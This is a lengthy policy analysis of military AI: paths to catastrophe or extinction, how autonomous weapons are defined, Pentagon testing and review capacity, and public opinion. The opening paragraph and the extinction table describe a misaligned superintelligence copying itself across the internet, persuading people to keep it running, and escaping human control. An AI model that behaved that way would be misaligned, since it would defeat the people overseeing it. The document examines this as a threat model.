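Weapons may matter least on this path. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to keep it running, or offer to help a foreign government dominate the world. A system able to do those things would not need anything from the Pentagon. Military access matters more for weaker systems, because a model that could never seize a weapon might still do great damage with one an armed force gave it.

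### From catastrophe to extinction

All five paths could contribute to a catastrophe. Extinction requires more:

| Path | Likely worst result on its own | What extinction would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Flash war | A major war, perhaps nuclear | Fallout, cold and famine that leave no surviving group anywhere |
| AI in nuclear warning and command | Nuclear war | The same |
| Swarms | Massacre or genocide | An attacker who wants everyone dead, and drones that find people everywhere |
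| Race | Faulty systems in service | Completion of another path |
| Misaligned system | Loss of human control | Control that people never regain, or a system that kills everyone |

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, and his colleagues found that AI could possibly cause human extinction but that this would be extremely difficult, that nuclear war was an unlikely route to it, and that pandemics were a bigger threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer called pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than "AI doom."

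Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would not need to kill everyone at once. It would first take control and could then kill people over time, much as regimes have killed populations already under their control. This is a fair answer to the RAND study, but it depends on the claim that nobody would ever regain control. It also assumes that the AI would have some reason to kill people and could run power plants and chip factories without them.

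Of the five paths, only the misaligned system leads to extinction without depending on another path, and buying fewer weapons would help least against it. The other four mainly concern catastrophe short of extinction, which is reason enough to take them seriously, since a nuclear war that spared a tenth of humanity would still kill more than seven billion people.

### Who has given the warnings

The best-known recent warning came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that several researchers agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote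 that concern generally rises with seniority. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a meaningful risk. They were all speaking about advanced AI in general, not weapons. So were the lawmakers who responded, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants an agreement with China to ban superintelligence.

Officials and former officers who speak about weapons tend to make narrower claims. In July, UN Secretary-General Guterres called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" (Hale, 2026, *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*), a moral judgment that doesn't depend on whether the weapons threaten anyone's survival. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, talks about escalation, and Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, talks about speed without proper testing. Officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches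 military operation over AI-generated information* warned that mishaps with military AI could cause "catastrophic miscalculations."

According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's top research and engineering official, dismissed fears on September 10 that AI would destroy humanity, calling them part of a "doom loop." He said that markets, industry cooperation and work with government could reduce the harms. Michael's office also runs the Barrier Removal Board, so his view is directly relevant to how the Pentagon weighs speed against testing. Four days later, Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax."

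### What critics say, and the replies

Armed forces have strong reasons to want control of their weapons, since no commander wants one that might attack friendly troops or start a war the government did not order. Scharre finds a strong belief among American officers that people should stay in the loop, and notes that militaries often adopt new ways of fighting slowly. The counterargument is that an opponent can pressure them into giving up control. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if rivals fielded machines that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were worse. In a flash war, both governments may also want to stop and be unable to. The criticism therefore weakens warnings that leaders will knowingly give machines the final decision, but it weakens warnings about accidents much less.

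A related criticism is that institutions slow AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that safety concerns hold back adoption in high-stakes fields. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and reading an enemy's intentions in a crisis is a highly open-ended task.

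These arguments concern institutions in general and are harder to apply to the Pentagon. Hegseth's January orders aim to remove this kind of delay, and war speeds up adoption, as Ukraine has shown. But orders alone cannot supply the engineers with security clearances that the Pentagon lacks. Slow adoption would help only if people used the extra time to make the systems safer. Kapoor and colleagues favor a broad set of defenses centered on resilience. For nuclear forces, resilience could mean weapons that survive a first strike, so that no leader has to decide within minutes whether to trust a warning.

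Other critics object that talk of future extinction distracts from the people whom AI-enabled weapons are killing now. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, makes that case. Biddle's example is an American intelligence report from spring 2026, written with a language model, which falsely claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military had prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle complains that the incident received little attention while politicians argued about rogue AI.

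The bills in Congress partly support that complaint. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would require the biggest AI companies to build a way to shut their systems down quickly, but that would not have stopped an analyst from circulating a false report. Still, people can worry about more than one danger, and someone worried about accidental nuclear war has good reason to care about that ship. Biddle also weakens the point by writing that the incident could have led to human extinction. If the RAND study is right, even a nuclear war with China probably would not have caused extinction.

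The last criticism is that nobody can support the probabilities with data. Axios notes that no scientific method exists for calculating the odds that AI will kill off humanity. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgment, as are the answers in a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such surveys show that concern is common among people who know the technology, but not that it is accurate.

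Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Governments also prepare for nuclear war without knowing how likely it is. Some people go further and multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people counts as eight million expected deaths. The result depends on the probability chosen, and a critic who assumed one in a billion would get eight expected deaths from the same formula.

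Researchers can learn more by studying the individual steps that could lead to catastrophe than by estimating its overall probability. Testers can set two sides' drones against each other in an exercise to see whether the shooting spreads, or measure how often officers reject a false warning. They cannot stage the loss of control of a superintelligence to see whether people could regain it.

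## How the weapons are defined and described

The decision to test a weapon depends partly on what people call it. According to the Congressional Research Service, international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. As a result, an official can say that a person chose the target of a strike while a critic says that a machine did, and both can be right under different definitions.

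### Who selected the target?

The American test for an autonomous weapon is whether it can "select and engage" targets on its own. Few people dispute that engaging a target means attacking it. But the law professor Aurel Sari points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that there is no authoritative account of what selecting one involves. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, political leaders decide which kinds of target are allowed, intelligence staff build a file on each candidate, lawyers and commanders approve some of them, and troops confirm the identification just before they fire. An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part. For example, when a soldier sends the Lapwing after one type of missile launcher, the army has already selected the type, and the classifier selects which launcher of that type to attack.

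The ambiguity may help explain how a Pentagon official could tell NOTUS that a human operator has always been in the loop. A human chooses the category of target, so the statement is true if choosing the category counts as selecting the target. Britain used its own narrow reading in 2018, when it suggested that the Phalanx gun detects targets that fit parameters set by its controller but does not select them by its own reasoning. Under American policy, the same gun is an autonomous weapon.

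The word also affects when commanders must meet a legal duty. Additional Protocol I requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The Red Cross holds that commanders must do this before activation, for every strike the weapon might make. Sari argues instead that the duty concerns the particular object that gets hit. Nobody knows at launch which object that will be, so commanders cannot fully meet the duty then. If Sari is right, the legal question includes the accuracy of the Lapwing's classifier, and lawyers would need to know much more than whether the army chose a lawful type of target.

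### The American, Red Cross and Chinese tests

Like the American definition, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) refers to weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. It adds that sensors trigger the strike when something fits a general "target profile," such as a shape or a heat signature, so the user cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. The ICRC therefore counts landmines, which are crude and contain no AI, as autonomous weapons. The Pentagon leaves mines out of its directive. Including them helps the case for a treaty, because it means that most states have already banned one kind of autonomous weapon.

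Both definitions leave out software that only advises. The ICRC treats decision-support systems as a separate concern.

China has proposed a much narrower test for what should be banned. In a working paper for the UN talks, China (2022) listed five characteristics of "unacceptable" systems:

- a lethal payload
- no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way to terminate the attack once it has started
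- killing "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets"
- the ability to learn and expand its own functions beyond what people expect.

According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a system must have all five characteristics on China's list to fall under the ban. The Lapwing attacks only one type of vehicle and does not learn in flight, so it would be legal even with its radio link jammed. Few armed forces would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills whatever it meets, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. China could therefore support the ban and give up almost nothing. Lawfare raised the same concern about an earlier version of the list, warning that it might implicitly legitimize everything outside it. China has said, however, that its classification should not hamper further discussion of the definition.

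Small wording changes in the UN talks also affect which weapons the definition covers. Sari records that the chair's draft of November 2024 covered systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By June 5, 2026, it read "identify, select, and engage." A weapon that chose among targets a person had already identified could meet the first wording but not the second, which requires all three functions. The later draft also excludes any system when the people running the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets." In August, ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the characterization then in the draft report and not to narrow it.

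### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

In response to the order to update Directive 3000.09, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argue that the Pentagon still looks for autonomy in the drone, even though the decision to strike is moving into the software that commands it. They would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent," in a munition or in the software directing it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

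The paper then uses a different and far wider test, under which the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction." A program that ranks targets for an officer to approve fails the first test, because a person still intervenes, but meets the second. A program that decides which battery gets ammunition might also meet the second. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two versions, and the wider one would send a great deal of ordinary software to reviewers, who are already scarce.

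Tan, writing in Just Security, wants to keep the existing categories and clarify them. One of Tan's examples concerns the "specific target group" that an operator may choose for a semi-autonomous weapon. In it, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes ago. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan finds it unclear whether the swarm may search for and attack them one by one, or who would be responsible if the attacks broke the law.

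Tan also shows that a weapon's category depends heavily on how troops use it. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed it as supervised by an operator. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. Tan warns that contractors will use whatever description wins the contract.

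Both proposals describe "agentic" software, which plans and carries out a series of steps, as a poor fit for the current text. A hypothetical program called Dispatcher shows why the choice between them matters. It combines video from reconnaissance drones, finds enemy vehicles and assigns each one to an armed drone. In one mode, an officer approves every attack. In the other, the officer marks an area and a type of vehicle, and Dispatcher sends the drones to strike without further approval.

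| Definition | Officer approves each attack | Dispatcher sends the drones itself |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No check under the directive if Dispatcher is a stand-alone tool; testing and legal review if it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Testing, legal review and both stages of senior review, if officials treat software and drones as one system |
| CSIS | Not autonomous under the definition, but within the directive's scope under the wider test | The software alone needs testing, legal review and senior review |
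| Tan | As now, with clearer guidance on where such software belongs | As now, with the answer written into the directive |
| ICRC | Decision support, outside the definition | Weapons review for states bound by Article 36, and the limits of any new treaty |
| China | No ban; ordinary weapons review | No ban unless Dispatcher has all five characteristics; ordinary weapons review |

The "if" in the first row could let a weapon escape senior review. Suppose one office buys Dispatcher, which carries no explosives but selects targets for drones to attack, and another office buys the drones. Reviewed separately, neither system both selects and engages targets. The drones would not properly qualify as semi-autonomous either, because no person has selected the target, but an office that looked only at the drones might not notice that.

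Existing terms can probably close this gap. Sari quotes a US Army regulation that defines a weapon system as the weapon and the components it needs to operate. If the drones cannot strike without Dispatcher, Dispatcher is one of those components. The UN draft supports this reading, since it refers to "functionally integrated technological components." This favors Tan's approach, provided the Pentagon puts the interpretation in writing. The advantage of the CSIS proposal is that reviewers would examine the software itself, and only once, however many kinds of drone the services later connected to it.

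How a system is labeled also determines what U.S. lawmakers learn about it. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* added legal reviews to what the Pentagon must report about approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. Those reports do not cover software classed as decision support.

Senators have instead tried to specify what people must be able to do. The committee bill described by the Arms Control Association would require ways to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, as well as records of the data and logic behind each target selection. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. NOTUS objects that the bill still does not explain what "appropriate levels of human judgment" would look like. The objection is fair, because the bill lists features of the machine but sets no standard for how long or how carefully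 an officer must think. Still, records of target selection would be useful under any definition.

### Race, killer robots and extinction

Outside the legal texts, people choose words to persuade. In NSPM-11, the White House promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries." Hegseth, who has made "lethality" a central aim of the department, wants an "AI-first" force. This language draws attention to the harm delay could do and to what rivals are building, but obscures the risk that a weapon delivered on time will hit the wrong target, such as a tractor. Nobody measures an advantage over adversaries by counting such mistakes.

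Annett and Giordano, who work at the National Defense University but do not speak for it, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) that competitive pressure can reduce "institutional tolerance for deep evaluation." They offer no measurements, but the January strategy fits their account because it includes testing in a list about blockers. The CSIS paper stretches the comparison with a race by likening the first country to build software for directing autonomous forces to the first country with a nuclear bomb. The paper also reports that Ukraine and Russia both already have early versions of this software, yet neither has won the war with it.

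Human Rights Watch subtitled its 2012 report "The Case against Killer Robots," and Asia Times describes "killer robots" as a media nickname for autonomous weapons. The UN and the Red Cross expressed a similar fear more soberly in a joint statement in August 2026, which warned of "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (quoted in Al-Monitor, 2026). Both phrases draw attention to the people killed, whom descriptions of the weapons' military advantages leave out.

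They leave out how most of these weapons are used today. The ICRC reports in its legal paper that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a person supervising. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), written to influence the November conference, opens instead by describing the weapons as "here – and spreading fast." The two papers are compatible, since the legal one also warns that these limits are loosening, but someone who read only the second would get a different impression of current use.

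The term "killer robots" also leaves out software that never fires a weapon. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A ban on robots that choose their own targets would not have prevented that error.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the best-known sentence about extinction from AI: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." The statement compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war and does not mention autonomous weapons. It is useful for raising harms too large for any weapons review to consider, but it does not help an official decide whether to approve a loitering munition. A procurement office sorts systems by what they attack and who controls them, while people worried about extinction sort them by how capable the underlying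 model is. A cheap drone with a simple classifier ranks high on the first scale and near the bottom of the second.

### How "responsible AI" changed its meaning

The five "responsible AI" principles of February 2020, reproduced in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), call for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for what AI does. Personnel must also take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias, understand how the system works, test it within defined uses, and be able to switch it off. The principles began as a promise about conduct, but the 2023 directive made them a condition of approval, so a weapon could in theory fail its review for not meeting them.

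Hegseth's January 2026 redefinition kept the phrase "responsible AI" but narrowed it to mean systems that are truthful, secure and lawful. NSPM-11 drops the phrase and calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum uses "responsible" to describe commanders and agency heads, and "responsibly" before "accelerate" to describe how fast the government should move.

"Reliable" remains, and "governable," which included the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves, has become "controllable." The concern about bias has shifted from unintended bias in the department's own systems, in 2020, to "ideological bias," which the White House now forbids agencies to embed. The clearest loss is "traceable," which required methods and data sources that the relevant personnel could audit. None of the four new properties replaces it, so a model could be reliable and controllable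 even if nobody in the department understood why it mistook a truck for a launcher.

The word "human" appears only once in NSPM-11, in a sentence accusing competitors of neglecting human oversight. The 2023 directive uses the phrase "human judgment" at least five times. These counts show what the writers chose to stress, but they are weak evidence about what troops will do, because the memorandum leaves the directive in force until the Pentagon revises it. However, the revision must be consistent with the memorandum's policy section, which does not mention human judgment. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

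### What moves public opinion

In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 percent opposed fully autonomous weapons and 26 percent supported them. Campaigners cited such results as evidence that the weapons offend the public conscience, a standard that carries some weight in the law of war. Michael Horowitz objected that the question had been asked without context. His *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reports two experiments that described different circumstances to randomly chosen groups of Americans. People became significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when that would protect American troops.

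Talk of an arms race emphasizes those claims, so it probably does win support. The result also means that a poll that doesn't mention rivals or troops will tend to show more opposition than a government would face in a war.

Later work suggests performance matters too. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave Americans different information about the weapons and found that attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed the machine made more errors than a human-operated system. They found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove opposition, which is inconvenient for campaigners who oppose the weapons on moral grounds. Young and Carpenter found in 2018 that people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. This correlation may arise because people who already dislike the idea enjoy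 such films.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the words "killer robot," because Horowitz and Rosendorf's team varied the facts people were given, such as a rival's program or an error rate, rather than the label. The polls suggest that people oppose these weapons even without the label. In December 2018, an Ipsos survey commissioned by campaigners described weapons that independently select and attack targets, and 61 percent of respondents across 26 countries opposed their use in war. A repeat survey two years later found about the same level of opposition. Both surveys came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and many people have since seen drones used to defend a country as well as to attack one.

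## Does fielding outrun review?

Public support for these weapons depends partly on how often they make mistakes, which armed forces can establish only by testing them. Whether that work keeps up depends on what people mean by fielding having "outrun" review. They may mean that troops use a weapon without a required check, that officials shorten or waive the check, or that armed forces buy systems faster than they hire people to examine them, so that every formal step still takes place but with less scrutiny.

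There is strong evidence that US review capacity has fallen behind, but only mixed evidence that checks have become lighter. No public source confirms that troops have used an autonomous weapon that had not undergone a required check. Much of what is known comes from four audits that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published between December 2025 and October 2026.

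### Use without a required check

An army would skip a check if it gave the Lapwing to a unit for operations before the second senior review and without a waiver. Nobody outside government has shown that this has happened with a real weapon. In June 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported warnings from the Pentagon's own test officials that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* noted that GAO had found a risk, not a confirmed case. But auditors work largely from records and interviews, so they might have found no case even if undocumented faults were common.

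Directive 3000.09 does not cover stand-alone software, so the use of Claude in the Iran campaign is not a confirmed case of fielding getting ahead of review either. The argument that the directive should cover such software is an objection to the scope of the rules.

The test officials were most worried about the "middle tier of acquisition," a fast route for building and fielding prototypes that skips many of the usual purchasing steps. They told GAO that the services could use it to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. In fiscal 2024, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) received $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, according to Defense News.

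The other 95 or so may still have been tested, since the services run their own trials, and many may contain no AI. If the army bought the Lapwing this way and DOT&E left it off the list, the munition would still need both senior reviews. But no independent office would approve its test plan, and the senior officials would have to rely on evidence from the service that wanted the weapon.

The nearest thing to direct evidence of missing safeguards is a survey in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. The auditors asked ten parts of the Defense Department, including all the main services, about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers:

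- Four said that no requirements for their project matched the department's "responsible AI" tenets.
- Four had not identified the project's operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment.

The answers about monitoring are the most troubling, because Directive 3000.09 makes monitoring a condition of fielding an autonomous weapon. However, the projects ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents, and the published answers do not show whether the three uncertain respondents were describing weapons. Nine of the ten had at least begun to set up oversight bodies. Ten cases are too few to show how common the gaps are, since the department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and officials thought the true number was higher. The respondents answered in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's January strategy,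 so the survey cannot show its effects.

### Shortened and waived checks

In November 2025, Hegseth announced a reorganization of the whole purchasing system around speed of delivery. He told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The speech is good evidence of intent, but it does not show which tests anyone dropped.

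The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight stayed between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year, according to GAO. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, and others because the Pentagon had canceled them or merged them with another program. DOT&E removed others because it decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. Only this last group lost scrutiny it would otherwise have had, so the drop of 92 overstates the reduction in oversight.

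Hegseth's reorganization also abolished DOT&E's deputy director posts, which had been held by senior executives with a standing roughly equal to a two-star general's. That standing helped when they had to tell a service that its weapon was not ready. Without it, the office can have less influence over what happens after a trial, even if the trial itself is unchanged. The deputies' duties went to staff who also assess individual programs. The director told the auditors he was trying to turn these staff jobs into more senior supervisory posts.

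The Barrier Removal Board and the deputy secretary have the power to grant waivers, but public records don't show whether either has used it. Neither has published a list of waivers. The 30-day deadline for new models also doesn't prove that testers left anything out.

Some rules have become stricter. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, treats AI-written code as "unverified input" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, and developers must keep a record of the models and important datasets they used. The instruction also requires each part of the department to verify that an AI-enabled capability performs well enough before deploying it, and to keep monitoring it afterward. But each part works out the risks and safeguards for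 its own systems, so a service in a hurry could set weak standards.

The older rules were not a good standard to defend either. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's testing policies lagged behind leading practice in product development. It wanted testers involved from the start, repeated rounds of testing with detailed computer models of the weapon, and steady feedback from users. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. Wood and Hamilton want much the same changes, and people who would field weapons first mostly do too. But the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of the 13, according to a letter released on August 12, 2026, by the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026).

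### Fewer reviewers, more to review

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut every function that was redundant or not required by law. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and said the office's extra work slowed the delivery of weapons. The office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order left 30 civilian posts and ended contractor support within seven days. Warren's letter puts the budget cut at almost 80 percent.

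DOT&E regained some posts and had 45 by September 2025, the same number GAO counted in January 2026. By then, after DOT&E had issued six rounds of layoff notices, a congressional funding law had paused layoffs across the government.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |
| Programs on the latest yearly oversight list | 265 | 173 | 173 |
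| Programs per post | 2.1 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The last row is a rough measure because it counts administrative staff but not military personnel. It also omits contractors, so it probably understates the initial loss. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, managed the Pentagon's raw test data, and when their work stopped, DOT&E's staff had trouble accessing it for about two months.

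Most of the restored posts went to teams that don't cover ground weapons. The space and strategic warfare team recovered from three posts to nine, and the cyber team from five to nine. The land warfare team, which would presumably handle the Lapwing, fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five. Staff also told the auditors that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. An evaluator without that expertise may not notice if a trial of the Lapwing uses too little jamming.

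GAO's auditors relied heavily on accounts from DOT&E's staff, who have an interest in saying that their office needs more people. GAO also acknowledged that the changes streamlined some processes. DOT&E's own *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is more positive. In it, Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, wrote that the office had continued its mission to ensure adequate testing. But fiscal 2025 ended only four months after Hegseth's order, too early for most of the consequences to appear. The staffing figures, which do not depend on anyone's opinion, show that posts fell much faster than the workload.

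Congress has tried to limit the damage from the reorganization of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. A separate spending law gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not delivered the report by May 2026.

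The office that promotes responsible AI across the Pentagon is also short-staffed. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for it, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while their organization was restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

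The working council that coordinates this effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including guidance on generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Joint Staff meanwhile had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other parts of the department were doing while it built its own oversight. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet. GAO recommended that the council get a charter and that the department address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email, but EconoTimes found them still listed as open in late October.

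The responsible AI office writes guidance and builds tools, while other officials approve weapons, so its seven empty posts do not measure how many weapons went unexamined. The council's lapse began in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, so his push for speed cannot have started it. The lapse does suggest that this work was easy to neglect under either administration. As one example of the practical effects, the Marine Corps told the auditors that the department's responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, where much targeting work would take place.

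Reviewers also have more to examine. On May 1, 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier-model vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that it has not added evaluation facilities, staff or lawyers to match. Each model has its own faults, and each new version may bring others, though the work may not grow eightfold, since evaluators can reuse test data and some of the models may never be used by a targeting cell. Drone purchases may grow even faster. Even the House bill would give the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group more than four times what it received in 2026.

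The shortage of expertise extends beyond the military. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, at a time when reported federal use of AI had more than doubled in a year. The six main problems included access to experts, and early testing and continuous evaluation, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some of a mapping model's results with its partners because its contract did not include the necessary data rights. A military that made the same mistake with the Lapwing might be unable to give its testers the data they needed to check a new classifier.

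### Fielding is often slow too

New weapons are not arriving so fast that they overwhelm the testers. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed its July deadline for the pace-setting projects' first demonstrations and had made no statement about their progress. A demonstration comes well before fielding, so at least some of the flagship projects were probably not close to needing a final review.

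Replicator also fell short. Hicks wanted thousands of drones in the field by August 2025, but press reports at the time put deliveries in the hundreds. The exact number is not public. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture in large numbers. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could coordinate drones from different companies. These are engineering and manufacturing problems, and nothing in the Journal's account suggests that lawyers or safety officials held back working drones.

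Budgets also cause delay. The Senate Appropriations Committee points out that fiscal 2025 was the first time the military spent an entire year under a continuing resolution. These stopgap laws generally keep spending close to the previous year's pattern and make it harder to start new programs. A company may then wait months for a contract even if every reviewer has approved its drone.

These delays count against both the claim that the Pentagon is already rushing unsafe machines to the front and the claim that review is to blame for the lateness. Many of the Pentagon's showcase projects are late, and the drones did not arrive in 2025 even though DOT&E had lost most of its civilian posts. That cut came too late to have helped Replicator much, so this is not a fair test of whether less oversight speeds up delivery, but it doesn't support the idea that oversight was the main obstacle.

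Late projects do not mean that review is keeping pace, either. If six drones due to reach DOT&E at intervals over two years all slipped to the same spring, the same evaluators would have much less time for each one. A delay helps only if the department uses it to hire and train more people, and there is little public sign that it has.

### Britain's senior officers

Britain has tried to make particular people responsible for military AI. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued a policy called *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also known as JSP 936, which covers AI systems from the first plans to retirement. It calls for a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major part of the ministry, who answers for whether that organization follows the ministry's ethical principles for AI. In October 2025 the ministry published a report on these officers' work.

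The difference from the American system is smaller than it looks. According to GAO, one of the first tasks the Pentagon completed under its 2022 plan was to have its components name leads for responsible AI. Both countries therefore have named officials and rely on internal policy that ministers or secretaries can change without legislation. Britain's legal weapons reviews have a firmer basis because Article 36 binds Britain.

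The British report is useful because the public can compare it with later ones to check what has improved. The American audits are stronger evidence of whether review keeps pace, because the British officers are reporting on their own organizations. GAO works for Congress and had no reason to protect the Pentagon when it counted the empty posts. A country could look better than the United States simply because no outsider has counted its empty posts. Britain also buys far fewer systems, so a good record there would not show that its method could handle American volumes.

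### Waivers, reviews and incidents nobody can count

Congress has asked for most of the figures that would show whether fielding outruns review. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires the secretary of defense to list every lethal autonomous weapon that senior officials had approved, excused from review, started reviewing or refused. The first report was due on December 31, 2025, and was to cover all earlier years the secretary considered relevant. It is not publicly known whether Congress received it. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, compared with 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026), so a late report would not necessarily mean that anyone is hiding something.

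Even with complete lists, Congress could not calculate how long reviews take, because the law requires the date of each approval but not the date the review began. Congress could only compare one year's list with the next. A weapon listed as "under review" in one report and "approved" in the next might have been under review for two months or almost two years.

The U.S. Congress requires a notice of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. This requirement covers only waivers of Directive 3000.09, so if the Barrier Removal Board waived another testing rule for the Lapwing, the secretary would not have to report it under this law. The yearly lists and waiver notices must be unclassified, but the Pentagon may add a classified annex, which could contain the most important details.

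By July 31, 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore them, as Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes. They pointed out in their letter that the law requires an unclassified version for Congress. The Pentagon called the removal a "proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found on August 17 that the files were still on the Pentagon's site without any links to them, and posted its own copies.

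Incidents are the hardest to count. Journalists revealed that the military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false, AI-assisted intelligence report. If nobody inspects a mistaken strike afterwards, it may not appear even in classified files. Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many times each system failed and how often troops used it. Nobody outside the government has both numbers, and officials with access to the classified files may not either.

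## How much testing would show that an AI weapon is safe enough?

Testers know how often they ran a system and can check every result, so trials can supply the error rate that combat records usually lack. But that rate applies only to the version and conditions they tested, and with software that learns from examples, both can change within weeks.

### Why learned systems are hard to test

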